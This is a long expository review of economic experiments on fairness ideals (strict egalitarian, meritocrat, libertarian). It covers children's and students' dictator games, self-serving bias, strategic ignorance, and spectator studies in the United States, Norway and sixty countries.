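The children had 45 minutes to earn points by finding a given number on screens full of three-digit numbers. They could switch at any time to a website with games, cartoons and funny commercials, but on average they worked for 42 of the 45 minutes. Each child was then randomly assigned a price of 0.20 or 0.40 kroner per point. The children were paired with a series of others from the same grade, and each child decided how to divide each pair's joint earnings after seeing how long both had worked, how many points each had collected, and which price each had received.

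The model was almost the same as in 2007, but with a meritocrat in place of the liberal egalitarian. A meritocrat here thinks each child's fair share of the money equals his or her share of the points. Points reflect both effort and skill at spotting numbers, so this ideal matches the third row of the table above.

| Group | Strict egalitarian | Meritocrat or liberal egalitarian | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|
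| 5th grade | 64% | 5% | 31% |
| 7th grade | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| 9th grade | 27% | 36% | 36% |
| 11th grade | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| 13th grade | 22% | 43% | 35% |
| Business students, 2007 | 44% | 38% | 18% |

The standard errors for the children are between four and eight points, so the small differences between neighboring grades mean little. But from fifth grade to the end of high school, meritocrats go from almost absent to the largest group, and the share of strict egalitarians falls by about two thirds.

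A simpler analysis that doesn't assume any list of ideals supports the same conclusion. When the other child's share of the points produced was 10 percentage points higher, fifth graders gave that child about 4 percentage points more of the money, and the oldest pupils gave about 8 more. The price had a similar effect at every age.

Almås and colleagues think that growing cognitive ability explains part of this, because a meritocrat has to separate relevant from irrelevant information. But strict egalitarianism and libertarianism are both easy to apply, and only one of them became less common, so they infer that social experience matters too. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because they compared children of different ages at one point in time and did not measure cognitive ability or social experience.

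As the children got older, their views of what was fair changed, but how much they valued fairness relative to money stayed about the same. They gave away close to 45% on average, far more than the 27% in the 2007 experiment, and the median markup was only one or two percentage points. Average offers alone would not have revealed the change in their views.

The business students were only a little older than the oldest pupils and studied in the same city, but they included about twice as many strict egalitarians and about half as many libertarians. Given the standard errors, the difference in strict egalitarians is only just significant at the 5% level, and the difference in libertarians is not significant. If the difference is real, it may have more to do with the task than with the people. The pupils spent 42 minutes searching for numbers, which is a more convincing claim to money than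 the business students had from putting 200 kroner into one game and 100 into another.

In a second part of the experiment, the children divided points that nobody had earned. Each point was worth 1 krone to the child who divided them and 1, 2, 3 or 4 kroner to the other child, so giving points away could increase the total. Younger children paid little attention to this. Boys in 13th grade gave 37% when a point was worth 1 krone to the other child and 54% when it was worth 4, while the increase for girls of that age was smaller, from 42% to 50%. Some people evidently care about the size of the total as well as how it is divided, but none of the three ideals takes the size into account.

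With a multiplier of 1, the task was an ordinary dictator game with unearned money. Boys and girls in every grade gave a smaller share of this money than of earned money. Boys in 11th grade, for example, gave 28% of the unearned money and 44% of the earned money. The model predicts about the same average offer in both parts, because half of the unearned money was fair under every ideal, the fair offer for earned money also averaged half, and a child's markup in the model is the same in every situation. The unearned money always came second, and the ceiling on what a child can keep may explain a little of the gap, but the weight people give to fairness still seems to depend on how the money arose.

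### Students and everybody else

Most of what economists know about how stakeholders divide money comes from experiments with students. In *Social Preferences in the Lab*, Cappelen, Nygaard and colleagues (2011) compared 136 adults from the area around a business school with 120 of the school's students and 119 students of other subjects in Oslo, all in the laboratory. The adults resembled the Norwegian population fairly well in age, income and employment, although 61% were women and only 30% of those invited came.

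Everyone played ordinary dictator games with 500 or 1,000 kroner. The adults gave 41% on average and the students 27%. Among men, 36% of the students kept everything, compared with 5% of the adults. Economics students gave less than other students, who in turn gave less than the adults. The adults received 300 kroner for taking part and the students 100, to make up for the adults' longer journeys. The extra 200 kroner may have made the adults somewhat more generous, but it seems too little to explain such a large gap.

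Nobody had produced the money, so this comparison cannot be used to estimate what share of people hold each fairness ideal. It does show that one should not generalize the fairness weights from the 2007 experiment to Norwegians as a whole. Testing whether the mix of ideals also differs between students and other adults would require a game in which participants produce the money.

The same participants also played a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenters multiply it, and the second player decides how much to return. Among students, and among men in the representative sample, how participants had divided money as dictators was a good predictor of how much they returned. Among women in the representative sample, it hardly predicted this at all, and they responded instead to how much the other player had sent. A preference measured in one game may therefore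 not carry over to another, which a sample of only students would not have shown.

### When another person causes the bad luck

When the mix of fairness ideals differs between experiments, it is usually unclear whether the people or the task explains the difference, because both vary. *Social Risk, Fairness Types, and Redistribution* (Bortolotti, Kölle and colleagues, 2025) varied only the task, by randomly assigning the 353 people who divided the money, mostly students in Cologne, to three versions of the experiment. This makes it unusually good evidence on whether the mix of ideals is stable across tasks. These people were spectators with no stake in the money, so their choices cannot be used to estimate fairness weights.

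The spectators divided the earnings of 719 online workers, two workers at a time. Each worker had chosen between a safe 100 tokens and a risky option that paid either 300 or nothing. A computer drew the outcome in the control and natural-risk versions, but in the natural-risk version, taking the risk also benefited a third person. In the social-risk version, the third person decided the outcome, either sharing 600 tokens equally with the worker or keeping them all.

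The researchers first used an algorithm to group spectators who made similar choices, without starting from a list of ideals. Three of the groups matched familiar types, including "choice egalitarians", who even out differences only between workers who made the same choice. A fourth group, the "insurers", compensated workers who had taken the risk and lost, whatever the other worker had chosen.

| Earnings | What the workers chose | Libertarian | Egalitarian | Choice egalitarian | Insurer |
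|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 and 0 | Both took the risk | No change | Equalizes | Equalizes | Compensates the loser |
| 100 and 0 | One played safe, one took the risk | No change | Equalizes | No change | Compensates the loser |
| 300 and 100 | One took the risk, one played safe | No change | Equalizes | No change | No change |

Only the middle row distinguishes insurers from choice egalitarians, and only the last row distinguishes insurers from egalitarians. Across all three versions, 29% of the spectators were choice egalitarians, 23% libertarians, 22% insurers and 18% egalitarians. The remaining 8% followed no clear pattern. When the researchers applied the algorithm to the control version alone, they found only the three familiar types.

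The mix of fairness views depended heavily on who or what had decided the outcome. Choice egalitarians and libertarians together made up more than 60% of the spectators in the control and natural-risk versions. Under social risk they were a minority, and insurers were the largest group at 32%, followed by egalitarians at 21%. The average Gini coefficient after redistribution was 0.52 in the control version, 0.48 under natural risk and 0.41 under social risk. A follow-up study showed that spectators were not merely reacting to uncertainty about what the third person would do. Bortolotti and colleagues think that spectators expected people to repay trust and considered it unfair when they didn't.

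Spectators were randomly assigned to the three versions, so the groups should have held similar principles to begin with. Some who acted as insurers when another person let the worker down would presumably have acted as libertarians or choice egalitarians if a computer had drawn the same result. If stakeholders are equally sensitive to the setting, the 43.5% share of strict egalitarians in the 2007 experiment is an estimate for that investment game, and the same students might divide wages by a different principle.

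## How a personal stake changes choices and judgements of fairness

Suppose two people each invest 200, one at a return of 4 and the other at 2, and produce 1,200 between them. A woman dividing the money as a spectator gives them 600 each. A week later she is the high-return player in an identical pair, and keeps 800. This shift in her own favour is an example of self-serving bias, which could have worked in at least three ways.

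She may still think that 600 is fair but have kept another 200 because she wanted the money, in which case the stake changed her choice but not her ideal. She may instead have sincerely come to believe that 800 is fair because her investment produced 800. Or she may have looked only at the earnings and not at the investments, and so never considered whether two people who did the same thing should get the same amount.

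The 800 looks the same in each case. Further observations could tell the explanations apart:

| Explanation | She next divides 1,200 between two strangers | She learns her role only after studying the facts | The experimenter puts the investments in front of her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cares less about a fixed ideal | 600 each | Keeps 800 | Keeps 800 |
| She now believes 800 is fair | 800 to the high-return player | Keeps less, if a slanted reading of the facts produced the belief | Probably keeps 800 |
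| She avoided the facts | 600 each, once she sees the investments | Keeps less | Keeps less |

A variant of the second explanation is that she uses the libertarian argument as an excuse without believing it. She would then behave as in the first row whenever she no longer needed the excuse.

### Dividing for oneself and then for others

Konow's *Fair Shares* (2000) used the first of these tests. Pairs of participants prepared letters for mailing and earned credits for a joint account, which one arbitrarily chosen person then divided. In one version, each participant earned 50 cents a letter and had five minutes to work, with more letters than anyone could finish. In the other, both had time to finish exactly ten letters, but the experimenter arbitrarily credited one of them more per letter than the other, at rates between 25 and 75 cents.

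Konow's hypothesis was that people without a stake follow an "accountability principle", under which fair shares are proportional to what each person could influence. This is close to the liberal egalitarian ideal. If two people prepare eight and four letters at 50 cents, they earn $6, and the fair division is $4 and $2. If both prepare ten letters, at 75 and 25 cents, they earn $10, and each should get $5, although one of them produced $7.50. Strict egalitarians would disagree with the first division and libertarians with the second. (Someone with nimble fingers prepares more letters, and the experiment made no correction for that, so a meritocrat would divide the money in the same way.)

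Some participants divided money between themselves and a partner (stakeholders), some between two other people (spectators), and some did both. The spectators' divisions followed the accountability principle, but the stakeholders' did not. Konow explained this difference with Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. Someone who wants all the money but also wants to be fair feels an unpleasant tension, which she can relieve by taking less, persuading herself that taking more is fair, or doing some of both.

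Konow's model is general, but a simple version fits the formula used earlier. Let *m* be the amount her undistorted ideal assigns to her, *f* the amount she has come to believe is fair and *y* the amount she keeps. She chooses both *y* and *f* to maximize

*V* = λ*y* − β(*y* − *f*)² / (2*X*) − γ(*f* − *m*)² / (2*X*)

where the last term is the cost of deceiving herself, and γ measures how hard she finds it. The solution is

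*f* = *m* + λ*X*/γ and *y* = *f* + λ*X*/β

Her markup now has two parts, self-deception and self-interest. Suppose she thought 600 of the 1,200 was fair before she had a stake, gives 700 to the high-return stranger afterwards, and keeps 800 for herself. The increase from 600 to 700 is self-deception, and the increase from 700 to 800 is self-interest. Stakeholders' choices alone reveal only the total markup of 200. Konow's three treatments measure all three amounts, at least as group averages, and Konow concluded that self-deception accounts for a substantial part of what looks like selfishness.

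This kind of self-deception would have little effect on the type shares estimated from the 2007 investment experiment. Both parts of the markup are the same in every situation, so the only distortion would be that the estimated fairness weight reflects both. But the type shares could be biased if γ varies between situations. It is presumably easier to believe that one deserves 800 when one's own investment produced 800 than when each player's investment produced 600. A person's markup would then be larger wherever a respectable principle favoured her.

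Konow thinks something like this explains why dictators are much more generous in some experiments than in others, since the procedures and wording may make self-deception easier or harder. The measurement is imperfect, though, because a woman who has just kept 800 may give a stranger 700 to seem consistent, without having changed her mind. She may also drop a convenient belief as soon as it stops being useful, and the test would then miss it.

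### Learning one's side before or after the facts

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) changed the timing instead, in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. Their participants read testimony from a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One member of each pair then bargained as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. If they failed to settle, a judge's award set the payment and both paid legal costs. Before bargaining, each person privately wrote down what settlement would be fair and predicted the judge's award, with a bonus for a close prediction.

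When participants learned their roles before reading the case, plaintiffs expected an award $18,555 higher than defendants did, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When participants learned their roles only after reading the case and writing down their guesses about the award, the gap between future plaintiffs and future defendants was $6,936, and 6% of the pairs failed to settle. Both groups knew their roles and had the same money at stake when they bargained, so a desire for money alone can't explain the difference in settlement rates. Learning their roles early must have affected how people read the evidence or how they judged it afterwards. Participants also had a financial reason to guess accurately, so it is unlikely that they were only posturing.

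In a later experiment, reported in *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff asked some pairs of participants to list the weaknesses of their own cases before bargaining. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

The two sides may have held the same principle. Both could have believed that a careless driver should pay for the harm he caused, but disagreed about how careless he had been. In the fairness experiments, the facts are usually two or three numbers that the experimenter states outright. This gives people much less room to interpret the facts in their own favour than they would have in a lawsuit or a pay dispute, so these experiments probably understate how far a stake can distort judgement.

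### Choosing the principle that pays

Even when the facts are clear, people can still choose among fairness principles. Ubeda (2010), in *The Consistency of Fairness Rules*, describes a 1979 study by David Messick and Keith Sentis that used hypothetical scenarios. Participants, except those who always favoured equality, thought it fair to earn more than a partner who had worked the same hours, and thought equal pay was fair when they had worked less than their partner.

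Rodriguez-Lara and Moreno-Garrido (2012), in *Self-interest and fairness*, looked for the same pattern with real money. They paid dictators and recipients at different rates for their effort and compared the resulting divisions with the egalitarian, accountability and libertarian principles. No single principle accounted for the choices. The one that fitted depended on whether the dictator had the higher or the lower rate. They concluded that dictators choose whichever principle earns them the most.

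But a fixed ideal with a markup can produce a similar pattern. In the 1,200 example, a strict egalitarian who always keeps a sixth of the total more than she thinks fair would keep 800 whether her return is high or low. With the high return, 800 is exactly the libertarian amount. With the low return, the libertarian amount is 400 and the equal split is 600, so the egalitarian principle comes closest. A researcher who assigned each choice to the nearest principle would conclude that she had switched principles. The choices of low-return players can help distinguish the two explanations, because players who switch principles and take no markup should keep exactly half.

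Ubeda's own experiment observed each person's choices in many situations. Sixty Oxford students from 26 fields each played 20 rounds with changing partners. In each round, they earned 4 tokens for each word they unscrambled, up to ten words, and then each player faced a 50% chance of losing half their earnings. Both players proposed a division of what was left. They got no feedback until the end, when the computer picked one round and paid out one player's proposed division from it, at three tokens to the pound.

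The principle that pays best changes with a player's performance and luck, as these invented rounds show:

| Round | Total | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She solves 8 words, partner 5; she loses half | 36 | 18 | 22.2 | 16 |
| She solves 8 words, partner 5; partner loses half | 42 | 21 | 25.8 | 32 |
| She solves 5 words, partner 8; nobody loses | 52 | 26 | 20 | 20 |

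Someone who always chose the most profitable principle would be a liberal egalitarian in the first round, a libertarian in the second and a strict egalitarian in the third.

In 43% of the 1,200 decisions, participants gave their partner nothing, and in another 9% they gave fewer than 4 tokens. An equal split was chosen in 18.5% of decisions, while 8.8% matched the liberal egalitarian rule and 8.9% the libertarian rule. Some decisions matched more than one rule, and 22% matched none. Results from the first round alone were similar, with every principle represented. But when Ubeda tracked each person across the rounds, only selfish participants and strict egalitarians were consistent. Nobody followed the liberal egalitarian or the libertarian rule throughout, and the inconsistent participants were significantly more likely to choose the rule that benefited them most.

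The finding that nobody was a consistent liberal egalitarian does not show that nobody held that ideal. Giving nothing or half is easy in every round, but a liberal egalitarian has to work out, for example, that 32/52 of 36 is about 22. Someone who held the ideal and got the number right nine times out of ten would have only a 12% chance of getting it right 20 times in a row. Ubeda's method also has no category for someone who consistently takes a markup over her fair share, and would put most of her choices under "Others". Allowing an error of one token raised the share of classified decisions only to 82%, so small errors are not the main reason decisions went unclassified.

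These inconsistencies tended to favour the person making them, though, whereas arithmetic mistakes should go in both directions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each person applies one ideal throughout. The 2007 test for moral wriggling found no clear sign that people switched between ideals, but it had too little statistical power to rule this out.

People also choose between different kinds of moral motives. *Moral Motive Selection in the Lying-Dictator Game* (2022) describes a laboratory experiment that set fairness against telling the truth. Participants preferred to follow whichever was closer to their own interest. None of these choices shows whether people believe in the principle they pick. Someone who splits equally when that benefits them may have momentarily forgotten that they argued for merit in the previous round, or may be aware of the inconsistency.

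### Preferring not to know

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had dictators choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for the recipient, or $5 for each. When dictators could see all the payoffs, 14 of 19 chose the equal option.

In another version, a random draw determined whether the recipient's payoffs stayed the same or were swapped between the two options, so the $6 option might also be better for the recipient. Dictators could click a button to find out, free of charge. Of 32 dictators, 14 never clicked. Among the 16 whose payoffs were the same as in the first version, only 6 chose the equal option.

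Many of these people seem to have wanted to act fairly if they had to know, but preferred not to know. If they had merely cared little about fairness, they would have behaved the same way in both versions, and if they had cared a lot, they would have clicked. Another explanation is that some people don't bother to click buttons. Zachary Grossman (2014) tested this in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*. 45% of dictators stayed ignorant when they had to click to become informed, 25% when they had to click either way, and 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant. Much of the original effect therefore came from inertia, but a quarter of dictators still chose ignorance when it took no less effort than knowledge.

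The basic result also appears in larger samples. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined data on 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. When participants could avoid the information, about 40% did, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everybody received it.

Most of these experiments compare different people, but Matthey and Regner (2011), in *Do I Really Want to Know?*, had the same people decide both with full information and with the option of staying ignorant. Participants were again less generous when they could avoid the facts, and this drop in generosity was related to indirect measures of how much dissonance a person feels. This supports Konow's account, in which some apparent concern for others is really a wish to avoid discomfort.

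In these games nobody has earned the money, so the fact people avoid is what the other person will receive. In *Fair Shares and Selective Attention*, Dianna Amasino, Davide Pace and Joël van der Weele (2024) studied how people avoid facts about merit. They gave some participants a random advantage in earnings and recorded how much attention each person gave to information about merit and luck before dividing the money. Those with the advantage gave less attention to merit and kept more money. When the experimenters encouraged people to look at merit, the advantage had a smaller effect on how they divided the money.

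The advantaged participants also continued to favour the advantaged when they later divided money between other people. According to the first column of the table at the start of this section, this suggests a change in belief. According to the last column, the effect of encouragement suggests that participants avoided facts. Both can be right, because someone who looks at earnings and not at effort for several rounds may come to think that earnings are what matters. In that case, the second and third explanations are two stages of one process, and looking for a single mechanism behind everybody's bias would be a mistake.

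### "Just Luck": gains and losses from chosen risks

In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) studied luck that people had chosen to expose themselves to, whereas participants in the experiments described so far had no choice about it. Participants first chose between safe and risky options. Stakeholders and spectators then divided the earnings of pairs whose choices and luck had differed.

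A person who cares only about opportunities before the draw would leave the payoffs unchanged, because both players had the same options. One who cares only about outcomes would equalize all payoffs. A choice egalitarian, familiar from the later Cologne experiment, would equalize payoffs only between people who made the same choice. Suppose the risky option pays 800 or nothing and the safe option pays 300. The table shows how much a stakeholder could keep under each view.

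| Her situation | Only opportunities matter | Only outcomes matter | Choice egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gambled and won, the other gambled and lost | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| She gambled and lost, the other gambled and won | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| She gambled and won, the other played safe | 800 | 550 | 800 |
| She gambled and lost, the other played safe | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| She played safe, the other gambled and lost | 300 | 150 | 300 |
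| She played safe, the other gambled and won | 300 | 550 | 300 |

Cappelen, Konow and colleagues found that many participants considered only opportunities, but most favoured some redistribution after the draw. Many also treated inequality between two gamblers differently from inequality between a gambler and someone who had played safe. They report that these findings hold for both stakeholders and spectators.

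The last of these findings is the most informative about bias. In every row of the table, the stakeholder receives at least as much under one of the two simpler views as under the choice egalitarian view, so a person who picked principles only for profit would never need to be a choice egalitarian. When stakeholders still distinguish luck from choice, it is some evidence that they are applying a principle they believe in, and many spectators apply the same principle.

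The similarity between spectators and gamblers is only limited evidence that a stake leaves people's principles unchanged, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose half of all spectators care only about opportunities and half only about outcomes. If gamblers are paired so that one wins and one loses, and each adopts the principle that benefits them, all the winners will care about opportunities and all the losers about outcomes. The shares are still half and half, although many individuals have changed their minds. Researchers can detect this only by comparing winners with losers or by observing the same people in both roles.

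Anyone reusing the estimates from *Just Luck* should also read the two-page erratum that Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2016) published in the same journal, the *American Economic Review*.

### Which role reveals the ideal?

Many economists treat the spectator's choice as the true measure of what a person thinks is fair. Croson and Konow (2009) describe distortions from self-interest as an important obstacle to measuring social preferences in *Social Preferences and Moral Biases*. A spectator has no markup and no reason to deceive herself or avoid the facts. Although Konow's spectators had nothing at stake, they also took account of the number of letters and disregarded the arbitrary credit per letter, which requires some thought.

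A spectator's choice doesn't show how much weight she gives fairness relative to her own gain, so it is a poor guide to how she would divide her own money. If she applies a different fairness principle when she has a stake, it is also a poor guide to what she would then consider fair.

A spectator's choices may also fail to reflect her view of fairness. To equalize incomes she has to take money from one stranger and give it to another, and she may hesitate to interfere even if she thinks the outcome unfair. An experimenter would then mistake her for a libertarian. Her past may also affect her choices, even though she has no stake in the experiment. Amasino, Pace and van der Weele found that a few rounds of arbitrary advantage can affect later decisions about strangers, so decades of being well or badly paid might do so too.

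Part of the disagreement is about what a person's "true" fairness ideal means. If it is what she judges to be fair when nothing distracts her, the spectator's choice is better evidence, because a stakeholder's choice always mixes that judgement with self-interest. If it is the principle she acts on, researchers have to observe what she does when following it requires a sacrifice. Fehr and Wu add that people with a stake may also be responding strategically to social or material incentives, so even choices that involve a sacrifice must be interpreted carefully.

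Researchers can partly test whether spectators reveal a lasting ideal by comparing a person's choices as a spectator with her later choices as a stakeholder.

### When the same person changes roles

Few experiments observe the same person both as a stakeholder and as a spectator, and those that do mostly report how much the average division changes between the roles. In experiments by Konow and by Amasino, Pace and van der Weele, having a stake affected how people later divided money between others. Researchers may therefore infer a different fairness ideal depending on whether people divide as spectators before or after they have a stake.

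Rustichini and Villeval (2014) asked people, before they had any stake, which divisions would be fair or unfair in a dictator game, an ultimatum game and a trust game. A week later they played these games for money and then answered the questions again. In most situations, participants changed the range of divisions they called fair, adjusting their principles to fit what they had done. The changes came mainly from people who had behaved more selfishly and had the stronger bargaining position.

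These designs show that some people's principles change with their position, but not what fraction of people keep the same ideal when they change roles. The closest individual-level evidence concerns changes of situation within a single role. Ubeda found that only selfish and strictly egalitarian participants were consistent across such changes, and describes an earlier study by Jeannette Brosig and colleagues (2007) in which only selfish decisions were stable over time. Because consistent selfishness reveals no fairness ideal, strict egalitarianism is the only one of the three ideals that Ubeda's participants demonstrably kept when another would have paid them more.

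## Experiments in which people divide money between others

Spectators have nothing to gain, so researchers can learn more from a single decision by a spectator than from one by a stakeholder. This makes it practical to study thousands of people in an ordinary survey. Many of these surveys use a version of the six-dollar experiment, which Almås and colleagues ran in the United States and Norway and published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020. The workers first complete their task for a small fixed fee, knowing they may earn more. A spectator from the general population then learns why one worker in a pair has the six dollars and decides whether to move some of it to the other.

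There are three versions of the experiment, and each spectator sees only one.

| Condition | Who starts with the six dollars | What the other worker gets for each dollar taken |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | The winner of a lottery | $1 |
| Merit | The more productive worker | $1 |
| Efficiency | The winner of a lottery | 50 cents |

Spectators know that the workers weren't told about the payment before the task and will never learn who started with the money. So no worker tried harder in the hope of six dollars or will know that a stranger took some away. Spectators also don't know the workers' nationality, so an American spectator has no reason to feel closer to them than a Norwegian one does.

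The formula for a spectator resembles the one for a stakeholder. She chooses *y*, the share for the worker who has nothing, to maximize

*V* = −β(*y* − *m*)² / 2 − *cy*

Here *m* is the share she thinks this worker should have, *c* is the cost of redistribution, and β is the weight she gives to fairness. Her best choice is

*y*\* = *m* − *c*/β

If redistribution costs nothing, she gives exactly what she thinks is fair. If it destroys money, she gives less, unless she cares so much about fairness that the loss hardly matters. β measures how much she values fairness relative to the workers' total income, not her own, so it can't replace the fairness weight from the stakeholder experiments.

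For a strict egalitarian, *m* is one half in every condition. For a meritocrat, it is one half after a lottery but less when the other worker was more productive. For a libertarian, it is always zero, so the cost of redistribution does not affect his choice.

### From choices to type shares

Suppose 100 spectators see the luck condition and another 100 see the merit condition, and they choose as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

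| Division | Luck | Merit |
|---|---|---|
| The winner keeps all six dollars | 30 | 45 |
| The winner gets more than half, but not everything | 14 | 34 |
| Three dollars each | 55 | 20 |
| The other worker gets more | 1 | 1 |

Only a strict egalitarian would divide the money equally when one worker was more productive, so the 20% of people who did this are strict egalitarians. The 30% who left all the money with the winner of a lottery are libertarians, since no one else would make that choice.

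Estimating the share of meritocrats requires both conditions. In the merit condition, 79 spectators favored the more productive worker, but some of them would have favored any winner. The luck condition provides an estimate of how many, since 44 spectators favored the winner there. The difference, 35%, is the estimated share of meritocrats. The remaining 15% are classed as "Other". They correspond to the 14 people who left the lottery winner with part of the advantage and the one who favored the less productive worker.

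This method can estimate how common each principle is in a population, but not which principle each person holds, because each spectator sees only one condition. A spectator who divides equally after a lottery may be a strict egalitarian or a meritocrat, and one who rewards the more productive worker may be a meritocrat or a libertarian. Researchers could show everyone both conditions, but spectators might then notice the contrast and respond to what they think the researchers are asking.

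When each person sees only one condition, the estimates assume that the two groups contain the same mix of people, which random assignment ensures apart from chance. They also assume that nobody would favor the winner of a lottery but not the more productive worker. Without this second assumption, the table is compatible with any share of meritocrats from 35% to 56%. If the share were 56%, 21% of people would reward luck and not merit. Few people would defend such a view, so the assumption is reasonable, but the estimate is always the lowest share of meritocrats that the choices allow.

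The method also requires spectators to pay attention. Someone who ignores the explanation and splits the money equally looks like a strict egalitarian, and someone who ignores it and changes nothing looks like a libertarian. Only meritocrats need to understand why one worker has the money. Inattention therefore lowers the estimated share of meritocrats, which matters when comparing groups that may differ in how carefully they read or listen.

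The most doubtful assumption is the last one, that people who leave the money alone do so because they think the result is fair. The end of this section discusses it further.

### The United States and Norway

Almås and colleagues recruited 1,000 spectators in each country through survey companies. The samples roughly matched the adult populations in age, gender and region, although both contained too many highly educated people.

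| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Average Gini coefficient, all conditions | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Increase when merit replaces luck | 0.195 | 0.152 |
| Increase when redistribution is costly | 0.011 | 0.049 |
| Divided equally after a lottery | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Divided equally after a lottery, at a cost | 58.1% | 76.0% |
| Strict egalitarian | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Meritocrat | 37.5% | 42.5% |
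| Libertarian | 29.4% | 13.8% |
| Other | 17.8% | 8.1% |

Americans left more inequality in place than Norwegians did in every condition. The two countries had similar shares of meritocrats. The difference came from the other two types, since the United States had more than twice as many libertarians and Norway had more than twice as many strict egalitarians. This counts against the idea that Americans accept inequality because they are unusually devoted to merit. But with about 330 spectators per condition in each country, the estimates are rough. The five-point difference in meritocrats is not significant (p = 0.313), and the true share could be as much as 14 points higher in Norway or 4 points higher in the United States.

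Almås and colleagues note that the gap between 0.43 and 0.24 is strikingly similar to the gap between the two countries' national Gini coefficients. The similarity results partly from how the measure is scaled, since its textbook form would give only about 0.22 and 0.12 for the spectators.

The cost of redistribution had surprisingly little effect on what spectators chose. To equalize the workers' incomes, a spectator had to destroy two of the six dollars, and most in both countries still did it. The share of Americans who divided equally was slightly higher than when redistribution was free, though this is probably chance. These spectators mostly ignored the trade-off between equality and efficiency, which economists often treat as the central question about redistribution.

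Cost may still have an effect despite this result. The American estimate is so imprecise that the true increase in the Gini coefficient could be close to 0.09. The costly condition also had only four options instead of seven. A spectator who wanted to leave the winner with four dollars and give the other worker two had to choose between a more unequal split of four and one and an equal split of two each. Some spectators may have chosen equality because the compromise they wanted was not available.

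A follow-up study with 1,340 new spectators tested whether it mattered that the workers did not know who had started with the money. Some spectators heard that the workers did know. These spectators divided the money almost the same way as the others, which suggests that few people base their choice on whether the winner would notice the loss.

### Politics, education and wealth

In both the United States and Norway, conservatives left more inequality in place than other people. The average Gini coefficient was 0.51 for American conservatives and 0.40 for other Americans, compared with 0.32 and 0.19 in Norway. Even Norwegian conservatives left less inequality than Americans who were not conservative. Women left less inequality than men, with averages of 0.38 for women and 0.49 for men in the United States, and 0.20 and 0.26 in Norway.

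The cost of redistribution particularly discouraged Norwegian conservatives and Norwegian men, although neither result remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of groups compared. In *Fairness Views and Political Preferences*, Daniel Müller and Sander Renes (2021) found a related difference among spectators in a large German sample. People on the left were more often strict egalitarians, while people on the right more often tried to make the total as large as possible. People within a country may therefore differ more over efficiency than the small average effect suggests.

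The results for education are harder to interpret. Highly educated Americans accepted more inequality than less educated Americans, while in Norway education made no significant difference. In *The effect of education, income inequality and merit on inequality acceptance*, a comment on the US–Norway study, Barr and Miller (2019) point out that this contrast appears only when the inequality comes from a difference in productivity. They connect the contrast to the countries' different levels of income inequality.

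One possible explanation, which Almås and colleagues also mention, is self-serving bias. Education pays especially well in an unequal society, so educated people there have more reason to believe that performance deserves a reward. The spectators had a stake in that general principle even though they had none in the six dollars.

The evidence for this is weak. The estimated effect of education on the response to merit differs between the countries, but the difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.075), and it is not significant after a correction for multiple tests. Even if the difference is real, a comparison of two countries can't show that income inequality causes it, because the United States and Norway also differ in their schools, welfare states, politics and much else. Alternatively, education might make people more likely to notice the explanation of who won, though it is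 not clear why this would happen only in the United States.

People's choices also appear to vary with their wealth. In *Wealthy Americans and Redistribution* (2023), Alain Cohn and co-authors found that Americans in the top 5% by income or wealth accepted more inequality between other people than the rest of the population did. In their 2022 review, Almås and colleagues report that richer people within a country also tend to be more meritocratic. Neither comparison shows whether money changes people's principles or whether people with certain principles are more likely to become rich.

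### Sixty countries

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest experiment of this kind, with more than 65,000 spectators. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in September 2026.

The researchers added the experiment to the 2018 Gallup World Poll, a survey of representative samples from many countries. Draft slides of the same name by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) list the 60 countries, which include all the large economies and have about 80% of the world's population. At least 1,000 people took part in each country, with larger samples in Russia (2,000), India (3,000) and China (3,600). All the workers came from the same online platform. The researchers adjusted the six dollars for differences in purchasing power.

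To simplify the task, the experimenters cut the choice to three options. A spectator could leave the winner with $6 and the other worker with nothing, change the division to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3. In the efficiency condition, the last two options became $3.60 and $1.20, or $2 each. Redistribution therefore destroyed half of what the spectator took from the winner, as in the US–Norway experiment.

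The middle option has a Gini coefficient of 0.5. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* reports that the average coefficient for all countries together was 0.366 after a lottery, 0.417 after a lottery when redistribution was costly, and 0.678 when the more productive worker won. Replacing luck with merit raised the average as much as if 31 in every 100 spectators had switched from dividing equally to leaving the winner with everything. Introducing the cost raised it as much as if five in every 100 had switched.

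That cost effect, 0.051, is almost the same as the one in the smaller Norwegian sample, where it was not quite significant. Here, with so many participants, it is clearly different from zero, so the earlier study probably had too few participants to show a significant effect. On average, cost matters to people only about a sixth as much as the reason one worker has the money.

*The world's inequality paradox* (Rutar, 2026) reports estimated global shares of 37% meritocrats, 37% libertarians and 27% strict egalitarians (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). These shares are consistent with the Gini coefficients. If 37% of spectators left the lottery result alone and everyone else divided equally, the average Gini coefficient would be 0.37. If all the libertarians and meritocrats left the more productive worker with everything, the average in the merit condition would be about 0.73.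 The observed average was lower, so roughly a tenth of spectators must have chosen the middle option.

These shares are not directly comparable with those for the United States and Norway. Almås and colleagues explain in their review that the global study counts everyone who accepts some inequality after a lottery as a libertarian, including people whom the earlier study would have put under "Other", so the three shares account for everybody. The global study also assumes that nobody rewards luck but not merit. Without that assumption, the same choices would be consistent with a share of meritocrats anywhere from 37% to about 63%.

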